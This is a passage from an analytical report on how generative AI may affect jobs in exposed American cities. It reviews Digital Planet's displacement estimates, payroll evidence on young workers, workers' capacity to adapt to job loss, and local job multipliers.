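Most of the predicted automation comes from the 5 units in step 3. On a logistic curve, each unit multiplies a task's odds of automation (the automated share divided by the rest) by e, or about 2.7, so five units multiply them by e⁵, or about 148. A task that is 1% automated has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 148 raises them to about 1.5 to 1, which means the task is 60% automated.

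| Automated now | After 4 units | After 5 units | After 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 13% | 29% |
| 1% | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| 10% | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| 25% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

A task that AI hardly affects today can end up mostly automated or mostly done by people, depending on whether Digital Planet chooses 4 units or 6. According to the method note, these units have no set conversion to years, so the "two to five years" in the headline is a judgement about how fast AI will spread, not a result of the calculation.

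The 25% starting level is also an assumption. If Digital Planet had used 12.5%, every other task would also have started at half its present level. A task that now starts at 1% would have started at 0.5% and finished at 43% instead of 60%. The most affected tasks would have finished at 95% instead of 98%. Both assumptions therefore matter most for the many tasks in the middle. In Digital Planet's own results, 33 occupations with 4.9 million workers go from losing under 10% of their jobs to losing over 40%, depending on the speed of adoption.

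Digital Planet notes that its central estimate is close to that of Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to displace about 6% to 7% of jobs. This is weak support, since the two estimates would not have been close with a slightly different choice of distance.

The choice of distance also affects how concentrated the losses look. After 4 units, tasks that started at 25% are 2.7 times as automated as those that started at 1%. After 6 units they are only 1.2 times as automated, because the first group has almost nothing left to automate. Faster adoption would therefore mean larger losses everywhere and smaller relative differences between office cities. The case for a distinctly regional crisis is strongest if AI spreads at a moderate pace, because very fast adoption would make losses elsewhere more like San Jose's.

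### What the borrowed relationship can predict

Step 5 has a more basic problem than the two assumptions. In the relationship that Digital Planet borrowed, an occupation that loses 10% of its tasks has about 12% fewer jobs than it otherwise would. If an occupation loses 40% of its work and average expertise stays the same, the predicted job loss is also about 40%. The prediction is 47% if average expertise rises by a fifth of a standard deviation and 33% if it falls by that much.

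These figures compare occupations with each other. Total American employment grew a lot between 1980 and 2018, so an occupation could lose share and still add jobs. Autor and Thompson state that their predicted changes are relative to the economy-wide average, but Digital Planet treats them as absolute losses and adds them up across the country. Past data of this kind can suggest that programmers will do worse than nurses, but they can't show how many jobs the economy will lose. The 9.3 million total therefore has much less support than the ranking of occupations.

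The changes in the historical data were also far smaller. When Autor and Thompson grouped similar occupations, the groups gained or lost at most about 8% of their tasks in a decade. Digital Planet applies the same relationship to historians losing 67% of their tasks within a few years. Employers might respond less than proportionally to such a large change, because someone still has to take responsibility for the work, or more than proportionally, by closing the whole department.

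Digital Planet argues that its results show augmentation leading to displacement, because the occupations where AI helps workers most also have the largest predicted losses. But both measures rely partly on the same Claude data, so an occupation whose tasks people often use Claude for will tend to score highly on both. Predicted losses also can't show how employers behave. The claim may still be true where demand is inelastic, but the index isn't independent evidence for it.

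The finding that losses in finance fall mainly on lower-paid staff calls for similar caution. Digital Planet draws this conclusion because the share of income lost is smaller than the share of jobs lost, with a ratio of 0.89. However, it values lost jobs at median pay and all jobs at mean pay, which is usually higher. If mean pay in finance occupations is about 12% above the median, losses spread evenly across those occupations would also give a ratio of 0.89.

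### Leaving out new jobs

The index counts only job losses because, according to Digital Planet, evidence on job creation is still limited, and projections such as the World Economic Forum's rely largely on employer surveys, not observed results. Digital Planet plans to include new jobs when better evidence exists. It describes its results as scenarios, not a forecast, and says licensing rules, trade unions and slow investment could reduce or delay losses.

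The lack of evidence is a fair reason to be cautious about job creation, but leaving job creation out has the same effect as estimating it at zero. The predicted losses are also projections, and they depend on two assumed numbers. The version of Autor and Thompson's relationship that Digital Planet chose is based on the net change in tasks, counting both those that occupations lost and those they gained. Digital Planet applies it to losses only, which amounts to assuming that AI will add no new tasks to any occupation.

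Demand is probably a more important omission than new occupations. If cheaper software brings in enough customers, San Jose employers could automate half of their programmers' tasks and still need more programmers. The past data include whatever growth in demand followed earlier automation, but only as an average over very different occupations. Digital Planet does not separately account for how elastic demand is for software, law or auditing, or for the clients that one metro might win from another. These factors would most clearly distinguish a region that gains from one that declines.

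Exposure scores could underestimate job losses because they omit some effects. In *Predicting AI job exposure*, Evans points out that a "smartphone exposure" score in 2005 would not have identified taxi drivers, because few people foresaw a service like Uber. He also asks how many companies are safe from competition only because they employ buildings full of people to do dull work that a rival would struggle to match. An insurer's claims department might be an example. If AI lets a small newcomer do the same work, the insurer could lose its customers, and its city could lose the jobs of actuaries and managers as well as clerks, even if AI could do very little of the managers' work.

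## What has happened to jobs in exposed occupations and places

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so employers had four years to respond to generative AI by late 2026. Economists have learned a fair amount about what happened to exposed occupations, but much less about exposed places. An exposed occupation can shrink in a city that keeps growing, for example if San Jose's software firms hire fewer junior programmers while its hospitals hire more nurses.

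### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from American payroll records. In the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million workers. They follow a fixed set of these firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using Eloundou and colleagues' scores, and compare employment by age.

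Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed of five groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

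Many accounts give the fall as 16%. That figure comes from the November 2025 version of the paper, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) adjusted for changes that affected each firm as a whole. The 19% figure does not include this adjustment, so the two can't be compared to measure how much the gap grew. Without the adjustment, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs have not been leaving or losing them more often than before. Atkinson and Yamco, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, similarly find that young people's employment in exposed occupations is lower mainly because fewer of them enter these jobs directly from outside the workforce, as new graduates do.

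The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the shares of Claude use related to each occupation that were automation and augmentation. Where automation was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Augmentation had no clear association with employment growth for young workers and was associated with slightly faster growth for those over 40. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why other causes, such as higher interest rates, would produce the same difference between occupations.

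Base pay has changed little. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, pay should rise in exposed jobs if AI takes over the simple tasks and fall if it takes over the expert ones. Both effects could be offsetting each other, or employers may be slow to change salaries. ADP's base pay figures also leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs.

Payroll records don't cover people who were never hired. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, partly addresses this gap by grouping graduates by what they studied. Among those with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

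### Doubts about the payroll evidence

Employment trends in exposed occupations already differed from those in other occupations before ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office work held up better in the pandemic. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 13 of those points as a reversal of the pandemic boom, which was over by late 2022, and the other 17 as a new decline.

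Critics blame interest rates, which began rising in March 2022. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes Iscenko and Millet's finding that adverts for exposed jobs started falling faster than others in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. When they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated fall for the most exposed young workers stays at about 18%. But they concede that their measure uses rate changes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to office work in 2022.

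Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a much bigger difference, halving the estimated fall from 18% to 9%. Adding interest rates and remote work brings it to 8%, which isn't clearly distinguishable from zero. The education adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university. But if pandemic closures left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment is right and the original estimate is too high. The payroll data can't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

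ADP's clients also differ from American employers in general. In a large official survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only about 2% from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13% in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 21% and 23%. The sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where the official survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing faster than unexposed ones. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explains part of this. Places like San Jose and Manhattan specialise in the industries where the sources match, so the payroll findings may be a better guide to them than to the country as a whole.

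### Studies that find little or no effect

Studies of the whole workforce mostly find no sign that AI has affected employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarises a report from the Budget Lab at Yale University, which found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab's October 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Chandar, one of the three researchers behind the payroll study, also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs in a 2025 paper of his own.

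These results are compatible with the payroll findings because the affected group is small. In November 2022, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in ADP's data. An 11% fall in those jobs cuts the age group's employment by about 6%. But people of that age make up less than a tenth of workers in the data, so total employment falls by less than 0.6%. Over the same period, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

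*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the payroll study because it looks at the relevant group. It finds no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that includes graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher but also showed no significant increase. Some graduates may have taken work outside their field, as *Graduating into Disruption* suggests, or stayed in education. In either case, employment in exposed occupations could fall while unemployment stayed the same.

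### Office hiring in autumn 2026

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report a November analysis by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

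The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, but the fall of 700,000 does not. The analysts mention interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring as other possible causes. They also found that the share of job adverts that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021 in industries where AI use is widespread, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

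A generally weak labour market could explain some of this, since people without jobs suffer most when firms stop recruiting. But by late September the economist Guy Berger saw growing evidence that the American labour market was regaining momentum (Berger 2026, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*). If office hiring stays weak as other hiring recovers, a general slowdown will be a less convincing explanation.

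Employers have also been changing what exposed jobs involve. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. The average exposure of advertised jobs rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. About 52% of the overall decline came from firms advertising different jobs, and 39% from firms changing the tasks in similar jobs. A city's exposure could therefore fall without job losses, for instance if its banks still hired analysts but asked them to spend more time with clients.

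### Comparing places

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divided their results by region. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell by 19% in the states with the highest Claude use and least in those with the lowest. This is what one would expect if AI were the cause, but the technology downturn of 2022 and 2023 could also explain it. The western states had the largest technology industry before the downturn, and their residents were probably among the first to use Claude because of that industry.

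Comparing the same industry in different states avoids some of this problem. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a study of government records in which Tucker found that hiring of young workers fell in exposed combinations of industry and state immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Further adjustment suggests that some of the decline may have started earlier. The lab also cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment in exposed sectors grew up to 2024. Both findings may be right, because young people could be missing out on jobs in sectors that are expanding overall.

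The main result on local labour markets predates ChatGPT. Huang (2024), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, compared American commuting zones between 2010 and 2021 and found that the share of people in work fell more where firms adopted more AI. The losses were mainly in manufacturing and low-skill services, and among middle-skill workers. These findings may help predict how robots and warehouse software will affect a manufacturing city such as Toledo, but they are of little use for predicting how language models will affect lawyers in Washington.

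A 2026 paper looks at first like the missing evidence on places. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish exposure to automation, such as robots and rule-based software, from exposure to AI. They calculate the first from a region's initial mix of industries and the second from its initial mix of occupations, and use them to test four hypotheses:

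1. Automation lowers local employment and wages.
2. Its effect on employment is worse in rural regions than in cities.
3. AI exposure is higher in cities.
4. AI affects local labour markets differently from automation, and not always for the worse.

Their estimates support all four. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation exposure lowers the share of people in work by about 3 percentage points in rural regions and about 2 in cities. The same increase in AI exposure raises wages by 2.6% to 2.8% and hardly affects employment.

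However, these numbers come from what Tran and colleagues call an "illustrative calibration" of 120 regions over six years. They name no country, years or data set, so the estimates illustrate a method and are not evidence about any real place. Their model also leaves out every regional characteristic that stays constant over time. That includes AI exposure as they define it, which combines a fixed mix of jobs with a fixed set of scores. A study of real regions would need an AI measure that changes from year to year.

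*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* uses data from almost 5 million job adverts. It compares 1,383 neighbourhoods by how exposed their advertised jobs were to AI in 2018, well before ChatGPT, so firms' later responses to AI can't affect the ranking. After 2022, advertised wages were about 13% lower than the earlier pattern would predict for each standard deviation of exposure. Beijing also had a crackdown on technology firms, a pandemic recovery and a property slump in these years, but adjusting for all three makes the wage effect slightly larger. When the researchers randomly shuffled the exposure scores among neighbourhoods 500 times, only two shuffles gave a stronger result.

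The timing is less convincing. The estimated effect was 17.5% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and Chinese alternatives spread gradually, so an effect of AI should probably have grown between those years. The researchers suggest that it shrank because workers and firms had begun to adjust. Average wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods had also peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A second method, based on each neighbourhood's mix of industries, also found lower wage growth, but it failed a validity check because the neighbourhoods were already following different trends before 2022.

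If the Beijing result is right, a knowledge district can lose income without losing workers. The exposed neighbourhoods kept attracting highly educated people while the pay on offer fell. In American payroll data, however, starting pay for young recruits has no obvious relationship with exposure.

### San Francisco, San Jose and Washington

The San Jose area, which ranks highest on most American maps of AI exposure, had an unemployment rate of 3.7% in April 2026, according to the California Employment Development Department (2026). The rate for all of California was 5.5% a few months earlier, according to the department's *State's Unemployment Rate Edged Down to 5.5%*.

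| Change in jobs over a year | San Jose area, to April 2026 | California, to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and business services | +700 (+0.3%) | −63,200 (−2.3%) |
| Finance | −900 (−2.5%) | −15,100 (−1.9%) |
| Private education and health | +13,000 (+6.0%) | +156,700 (+4.7%) |

In both San Jose and the state as a whole, most of the job growth came from education and health, where much of the work happens in person. But San Jose kept its professional jobs, even though its exposure is far higher than the state's. If higher exposure simply meant more job losses, San Jose would have lost a larger share of these jobs than the state.

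San Francisco has done worse. Its unemployment rate was 2.5% in November 2022, according to YCharts' *San Francisco, CA Unemployment Rate*, when the national rate was about 3.6%. By June 2026 it had risen to 4.1%, only 0.1 points below the national rate (Axios, 2026). San Francisco and neighbouring San Mateo County had a net loss of 3,400 jobs in the year to November 2025, as gains in other sectors partly offset the loss of 4,600 jobs in professional and business services (San Mateo Daily Journal, 2026). More recently, the San Francisco area gained 14,500 jobs in the year to June 2026.

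These two cities are unusual because companies there build AI as well as use it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and investment in such companies pays for engineers, lawyers and office space. Local employment could therefore hold up even if AI were reducing demand for office workers elsewhere. London and New York also have AI companies, but they make up a much smaller share of the local economy.

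Washington has lost many jobs for reasons that have little to do with AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the reasons American employers give for announced job cuts. From January to September 2025, it attributed 293,753 cuts to the federal cost-cutting drive known as DOGE and 17,375 to AI, according to AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*. These are national figures, and employers don't always give the real reason for a layoff. But federal agencies and their contractors employ a large part of Washington's workforce, mostly in exposed office jobs, so anyone who compared only exposure and job losses across cities would wrongly blame AI for some of these cuts.

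### How to separate AI from other causes

Every comparison between exposed cities and the rest has trouble separating the effects of AI from other changes that affected the same cities. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, mostly in places that now top the exposure rankings. Higher interest rates hurt start-ups and investment banks, many of them in the same places. Remote work allowed firms to move San Francisco jobs to cheaper cities, and it may also have made them less willing to train beginners. Fairlie and Wu find some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely, so remote work deserves as much attention as AI as an explanation.

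Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they exclude technology firms from their data. This is a good test for occupations but a weaker one for places, because when Seattle's software companies shrink, local law firms and recruitment agencies lose clients and then jobs, and those losses remain in the data.

A better test would make two comparisons at once. Suppose that insurers in one city use AI heavily and those in another hardly use it, and that their staff numbers have changed as follows since 2022:

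| | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with high AI use | −8% | −3% | −5 points |
| City with low AI use | −4% | −1% | −3 points |

Comparing jobs within each city removes anything that affected all its insurance workers, such as a weak local economy. Comparing the two cities then removes anything that affected exposed jobs everywhere, such as the pandemic's effect on graduates. The remaining two points could be the effect of AI. Limiting the comparison to one industry helps because a technology bust hurts programmers more than cleaners, so comparing all exposed jobs in each city would still mix the effects of the bust with those of AI.

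Even this test could mislead if the insurers that adopted AI were already planning to cut staff. Ideally, some firms would have adopted it late for reasons unrelated to their prospects, for example because a regulator took longer to approve it. Researchers would also need several years of data from before 2022 to check whether the cities had similar employment trends.

The result would still describe only insurance jobs. To find out whether the city had lost work overall, researchers would have to count jobs in every industry and the people who moved away. They would also have to check whether firms in one city had taken clients from firms in the other, since that would make AI look harmful in the city that lost clients even if total employment had not changed.

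### The third premise so far

The third premise in the argument for decline is that exposure will reduce demand for labour in exposed places. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that American employers have hired fewer young people into exposed occupations than they otherwise would have. AI is probably one of the reasons, though nobody has shown how much of the fall it explains. There is not yet good evidence that AI has reduced total employment in any city.

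Low unemployment in San Jose doesn't rule out such an effect, because the effect would be small. If the whole 19% gap were due to AI and none of the young people affected had found other local work, a typical American city would have lost about 1% of its jobs, and a city with more office work might have lost 2%. Ordinary swings in local hiring could easily hide a loss of that size over three and a half years. Both estimates are far below the 9.9% that Digital Planet predicts for San Jose.

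If young people who miss out on a first job don't catch up later, the loss could grow without any layoffs, and the gap should start to appear among people in their late twenties. There may already be a hint of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that among 26- to 30-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen behind employment in the least exposed by 5% in one sample of firms and 7% in another. Only the 7% estimate is statistically significant.

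## How well workers in exposed places could find other work

Adaptive capacity is how well workers could manage a job loss, given their savings, age, transferable skills and local openings. It matters only after a job is lost, whereas exposure is about the tasks in the job and vulnerability is about how likely the worker is to lose it. For example, a bank that uses AI for its reporting might dismiss a financial analyst and an office clerk. Both jobs have an exposure score of about 0.50, but the analyst probably has more savings and would find another job more easily. Measuring adaptive capacity directly tests the fifth premise, that people and places will adjust too slowly to avoid lasting harm.

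### Building the index

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rate the adaptive capacity of 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of American workers. Their index has four parts:

1. Savings are the occupation's median wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debts. A logarithm makes each doubling count equally, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 adds as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000.
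2. Age is the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score.
3. Density is the number of workers per square mile in the places where people in the occupation typically work. It covers all jobs, not just those in the worker's own field, and it stands in for local openings.
4. Transferable skills are measured by comparing the skills and activities that O*NET lists for each pair of occupations.

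The formula for transferable skills is

transferability = Σ (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) ÷ Σ (jobs × (1 + growth))

where the sums cover all the occupations a worker could move to, and growth is the official projection for 2024 to 2034. An occupation scores well if its skills resemble those needed in large or growing occupations.

Manning and Aguirre limit extreme values, then put the four parts on a common scale by measuring how many standard deviations each occupation is from the average. Suppose an occupation is 1.0 above average on savings, 0.4 on skills and 0.6 on density, but also 0.4 above average on its share of older workers, which counts against it. Its result is (1.0 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.4. The final score is the occupation's rank, so 0.75 means its capacity is higher than that of 75% of workers.

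The four parts have equal weights for simplicity, but the evidence for them is uneven. Age has some of the best support. In one American study that Manning and Aguirre cite, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35 to 44. Savings let people search longer and cut their spending less, but most studies find that financial support after a job loss does little to raise pay in the next job.

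A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a similar salary in a new job. One study found that displaced Americans with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for people who hadn't finished high school, although Swedish data show the opposite pattern. A region that depends on high salaries could lose a lot of income even if all its displaced professionals found work.

### Which workers could adapt

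The most exposed quarter of occupations has 37.1 million workers. Of these, 26.5 million (71%) are in occupations with above-median capacity, and 6.1 million (16%) are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. If capacity were unrelated to exposure, the figures would be about 18.6 million and 9.3 million. Exposed workers are thus better placed to find other work than American workers in general.

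| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 0.68 | 1.00 | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.50 | 0.99 | 341,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 0.58 | 0.30 | 965,000 |
| General office clerks | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 0.59 | 0.14 | 1.7 million |

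Women make up 86% of the 6.1 million highly exposed workers with low capacity to adapt, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the version of the research that Brookings published. Opportunity@Work's *Advancing STAR Mobility in the AI Economy* puts the share of this group without a four-year degree at about two-thirds. Some well-paid professionals, including accountants, programmers and financial advisers, have only moderate capacity by the standards of highly exposed occupations, because their skills are more specialised or more of them are older.

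The capacity scores rank workers against each other, so roughly half of all workers would score above the median even in a depression, when hardly anyone could find a job. Some press coverage therefore reads too much into the 26.5 million figure. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *See which jobs are most threatened by AI* (2026), for example, takes the findings to suggest that most workers whose jobs AI transforms or eliminates "can bounce back".

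The advantage of exposed workers also comes mainly from two of the index's four parts, savings and density. They have more money and tend to work in big labour markets. Manning and Aguirre publish the correlation of each part with exposure and with the other parts, which is enough to estimate the index's correlation with exposure when some parts are left out. The correlation is 0.50 with all four parts, about 0.38 without density, and only about 0.06 without density and savings. Judged by the remaining two parts, skills and age, exposed workers are hardly better placed than anyone else.

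### Why one page gives 3.3 million

The National Bureau of Economic Research has two different abstracts for this research. The page for a book chapter by Manning and Aguirre gives 3.3 million workers with high exposure and low capacity to adapt, not 6.1 million. The chapter covers 300 occupations and 91.9% of the workforce.

The 6.1 million figure is probably the later one. It comes from a working paper dated 9 January 2026, and Brookings and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Manning works, both use it. The book is dated 2026, but the EconPapers catalogue lists Manning and Aguirre's chapter under 2025.

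Adding 56 occupations can't easily explain the whole difference. The number of highly exposed workers rose by 2.4 million between the versions, but the number who also had low capacity rose by 2.8 million. Some workers already in the data must have moved into the bottom quarter, unless the definition of low capacity changed.

A single occupation could account for most of this. The 6.1 million people work in ten occupations, and 2.5 million of them are general office clerks, whose capacity score of 0.22 is only just under the cut-off of 0.25. If clerks had scored 0.26, the total would have been 3.6 million. The abstracts don't say whether this happened, but it shows how much a small change in one score can alter the total. The broader finding is more robust, since clerical jobs combined high exposure with low capacity in every version of the index that Manning and Aguirre tried.

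### Technology hubs and state capitals

Exposed workers with low capacity to adapt are concentrated in very different places from exposed workers overall. Manning and colleagues calculated the share of workers in exposed, low-capacity occupations for 927 metropolitan areas and smaller towns, and found an average of 3.9%. The share is only 2.9% in San Jose, where Brookings puts exposure at 43%, and 3.1% in Seattle. It is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Carson City, Nevada, and in small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Universities and state governments employ many clerks and secretaries.

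According to MyNorthwest's *Nearly 73,000 Seattle jobs highly vulnerable to AI, new study finds*, 4.62% of workers in Olympia, the capital of Washington state, are in exposed jobs and have low capacity to find other work. The share in San Jose is about 2.9%. If AI displaced all of these workers and nobody else, Olympia would have the bigger problem. San Jose's risk lies mostly with its programmers and managers, who have higher capacity, and depends on whether they could still find other work in a local slump.

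Differences between places are small, though. The share of these workers ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%, but in nine in ten areas it is between 3.1% and 5.2%. Big cities also have far more of these workers in total, as Muro points out in Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026). The Seattle area has nearly 73,000. All of Oklahoma, one of the ten states with the highest shares, has 84,274, according to Brookings figures reproduced in Meador's *Job Vulnerabilities to AI* (2026).

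The map probably understates how much worse off small towns are. Each occupation has one national score, so a secretary in Laramie is assigned the same savings and the same local density as a secretary in Manhattan. The map therefore reflects each town's mix of jobs, not the number of openings there. On the other hand, the same savings would cover fewer months of rent in San Jose than in Springfield.

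### When many similar workers lose their jobs at once

Springfield, Illinois, had 28,300 government jobs in April 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees* (2026). A secretary who loses her job at one state agency would normally apply to another. But if the state introduced the same software in every agency, the others would be cutting secretaries too. San Jose's programmers would face the same difficulty if local software firms all cut staff within a year or two.

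Density is the least reliable part of the index when AI displaces many workers in the same occupation at once. Suppose a city has a million jobs. In a normal month, 200 of its analysts are looking for work and employers advertise 100 analyst jobs, so there are two candidates for each. If AI then displaces 1,000 analysts and employers advertise only 50 analyst jobs, there are 24 candidates for each. Total employment has fallen by only 0.1%, so the city's density is almost unchanged.

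Transferable skills would lose value at the same time, and the index would capture only part of the loss. Suppose an analyst could move into three equally large occupations: market research (similarity 0.9), management consulting (0.8) or nursing (0.4). Her transferability score is 0.70. If AI halves the number of jobs in market research and consulting, her score falls to about 0.63. If AI halves all three, her score stays at 0.70, because the formula measures how well her skills match the jobs that exist, regardless of how many there are. The index also relies on official projections, so it reflects a collapse in related jobs only if the forecasters expected one.

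Workers in exposed jobs may struggle to find other work, because the jobs most like theirs are often exposed as well. In *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026) studied workers without four-year degrees. Nearly 11 million of them are in exposed "Gateway" jobs, which have historically led to better-paid work, and almost half of the routes from Gateway jobs to better-paid ones are highly exposed. Less exposed work may require a licence. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require credentials or certifications. An index based on similar skills does not account for licences that workers lack,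 such as a nursing licence.

Savings would still help workers who lose their jobs. A programmer with a year's expenses saved can wait for a suitable job, retrain or move away, while a clerk with a month's expenses saved may have to take the first offer. But the extra time is less useful if the jobs don't come back. Some technology workers also hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, which could fall just as the layoffs begin.

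### What past job losses can show

Much of the evidence behind the index comes from closures and mass layoffs at particular firms. When one firm closes, its competitors usually stay open and may hire its staff, and big cities help displaced workers most in this situation. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that displaced workers in denser labour markets were less likely to have to change occupation. Another found that larger markets improved re-employment after firms closed, especially for graduates and people with specialised skills. Both benefits would probably be smaller if AI reduced the number of jobs across a whole occupation.

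Research shows that displaced workers lose more earnings in regions with weak job growth, so a technology hub in a slump might lose its usual advantage for people looking for work. Their losses also depend on the kind of job they move to. In one study, displaced workers who moved to more demanding jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. If hundreds of analysts compete for a few good openings, more of them will end up in less demanding jobs, even if they are unemployed only briefly.

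Recessions are a closer comparison in one respect, because many people lose their jobs together. After the 2008 financial crisis, the real earnings of American workers with below-median wealth fell by 10%, and wealthier workers lost less. Older people also had more trouble finding work. This suggests that savings and age still matter when openings are scarce. After a recession, however, employers want many of the same skills again, which may not happen after automation.

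Telephone operators are a better historical comparison, since automation eliminated what had been one of the most common jobs for American women. Research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, described in the Philadelphia Inquirer, found that operators who lost their jobs were much more likely than their peers to never work again or to end up in lower-paid work. Within a few years, though, young women were finding jobs as secretaries and in restaurants. A local economy can therefore recover for the next generation even if the workers who lost their jobs do not. The secretarial jobs those young women took are now among the most exposed to AI.

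Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their index "may be most informative when displacement is relatively isolated". If AI affects clusters of related occupations at once, they write, the number of jobs available may matter more than workers' individual characteristics. Manning and Aguirre add that displaced workers could spread the harm to jobs with little exposure. For example, if many clerks moved into childcare, childcare workers would face more competition.

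The index is probably a reasonable guide for an experienced analyst who loses her job while most other analysts keep theirs. It is much less useful for new graduates, even though the fall in hiring so far has mainly affected young people. For age, the main version of the index counts only a high share of older workers as a disadvantage, although one recent study found that job loss harms the youngest and oldest workers most. Graduates who have never had a job also have no occupation for the index to score.

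## How lost knowledge jobs would affect the rest of a local economy

If AI replaces an analyst at a Manhattan bank, a barista and a childcare worker may lose income too, although AI can do very little of their work. The fourth premise in the argument for decline is that such losses would be large enough to pull down the whole local economy. Economists' estimates of this effect for other kinds of jobs range from less than half a local job to five local jobs for each tradable job.

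### How tradable jobs support local ones

Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, distinguish four effects of a change in local jobs, and the local multiplier is their net result. Suppose a bank cuts 1,000 analysts. It buys less from local caterers, cleaners and recruitment agencies, and the analysts spend less on restaurants and dentists. Other financial firms have fewer specialists nearby to hire or learn from, which may make those firms less productive. The fourth effect helps the city, because with less competition for staff and space, wages and rents fall or rise more slowly, so some employers that had found the city too expensive can stay or expand.

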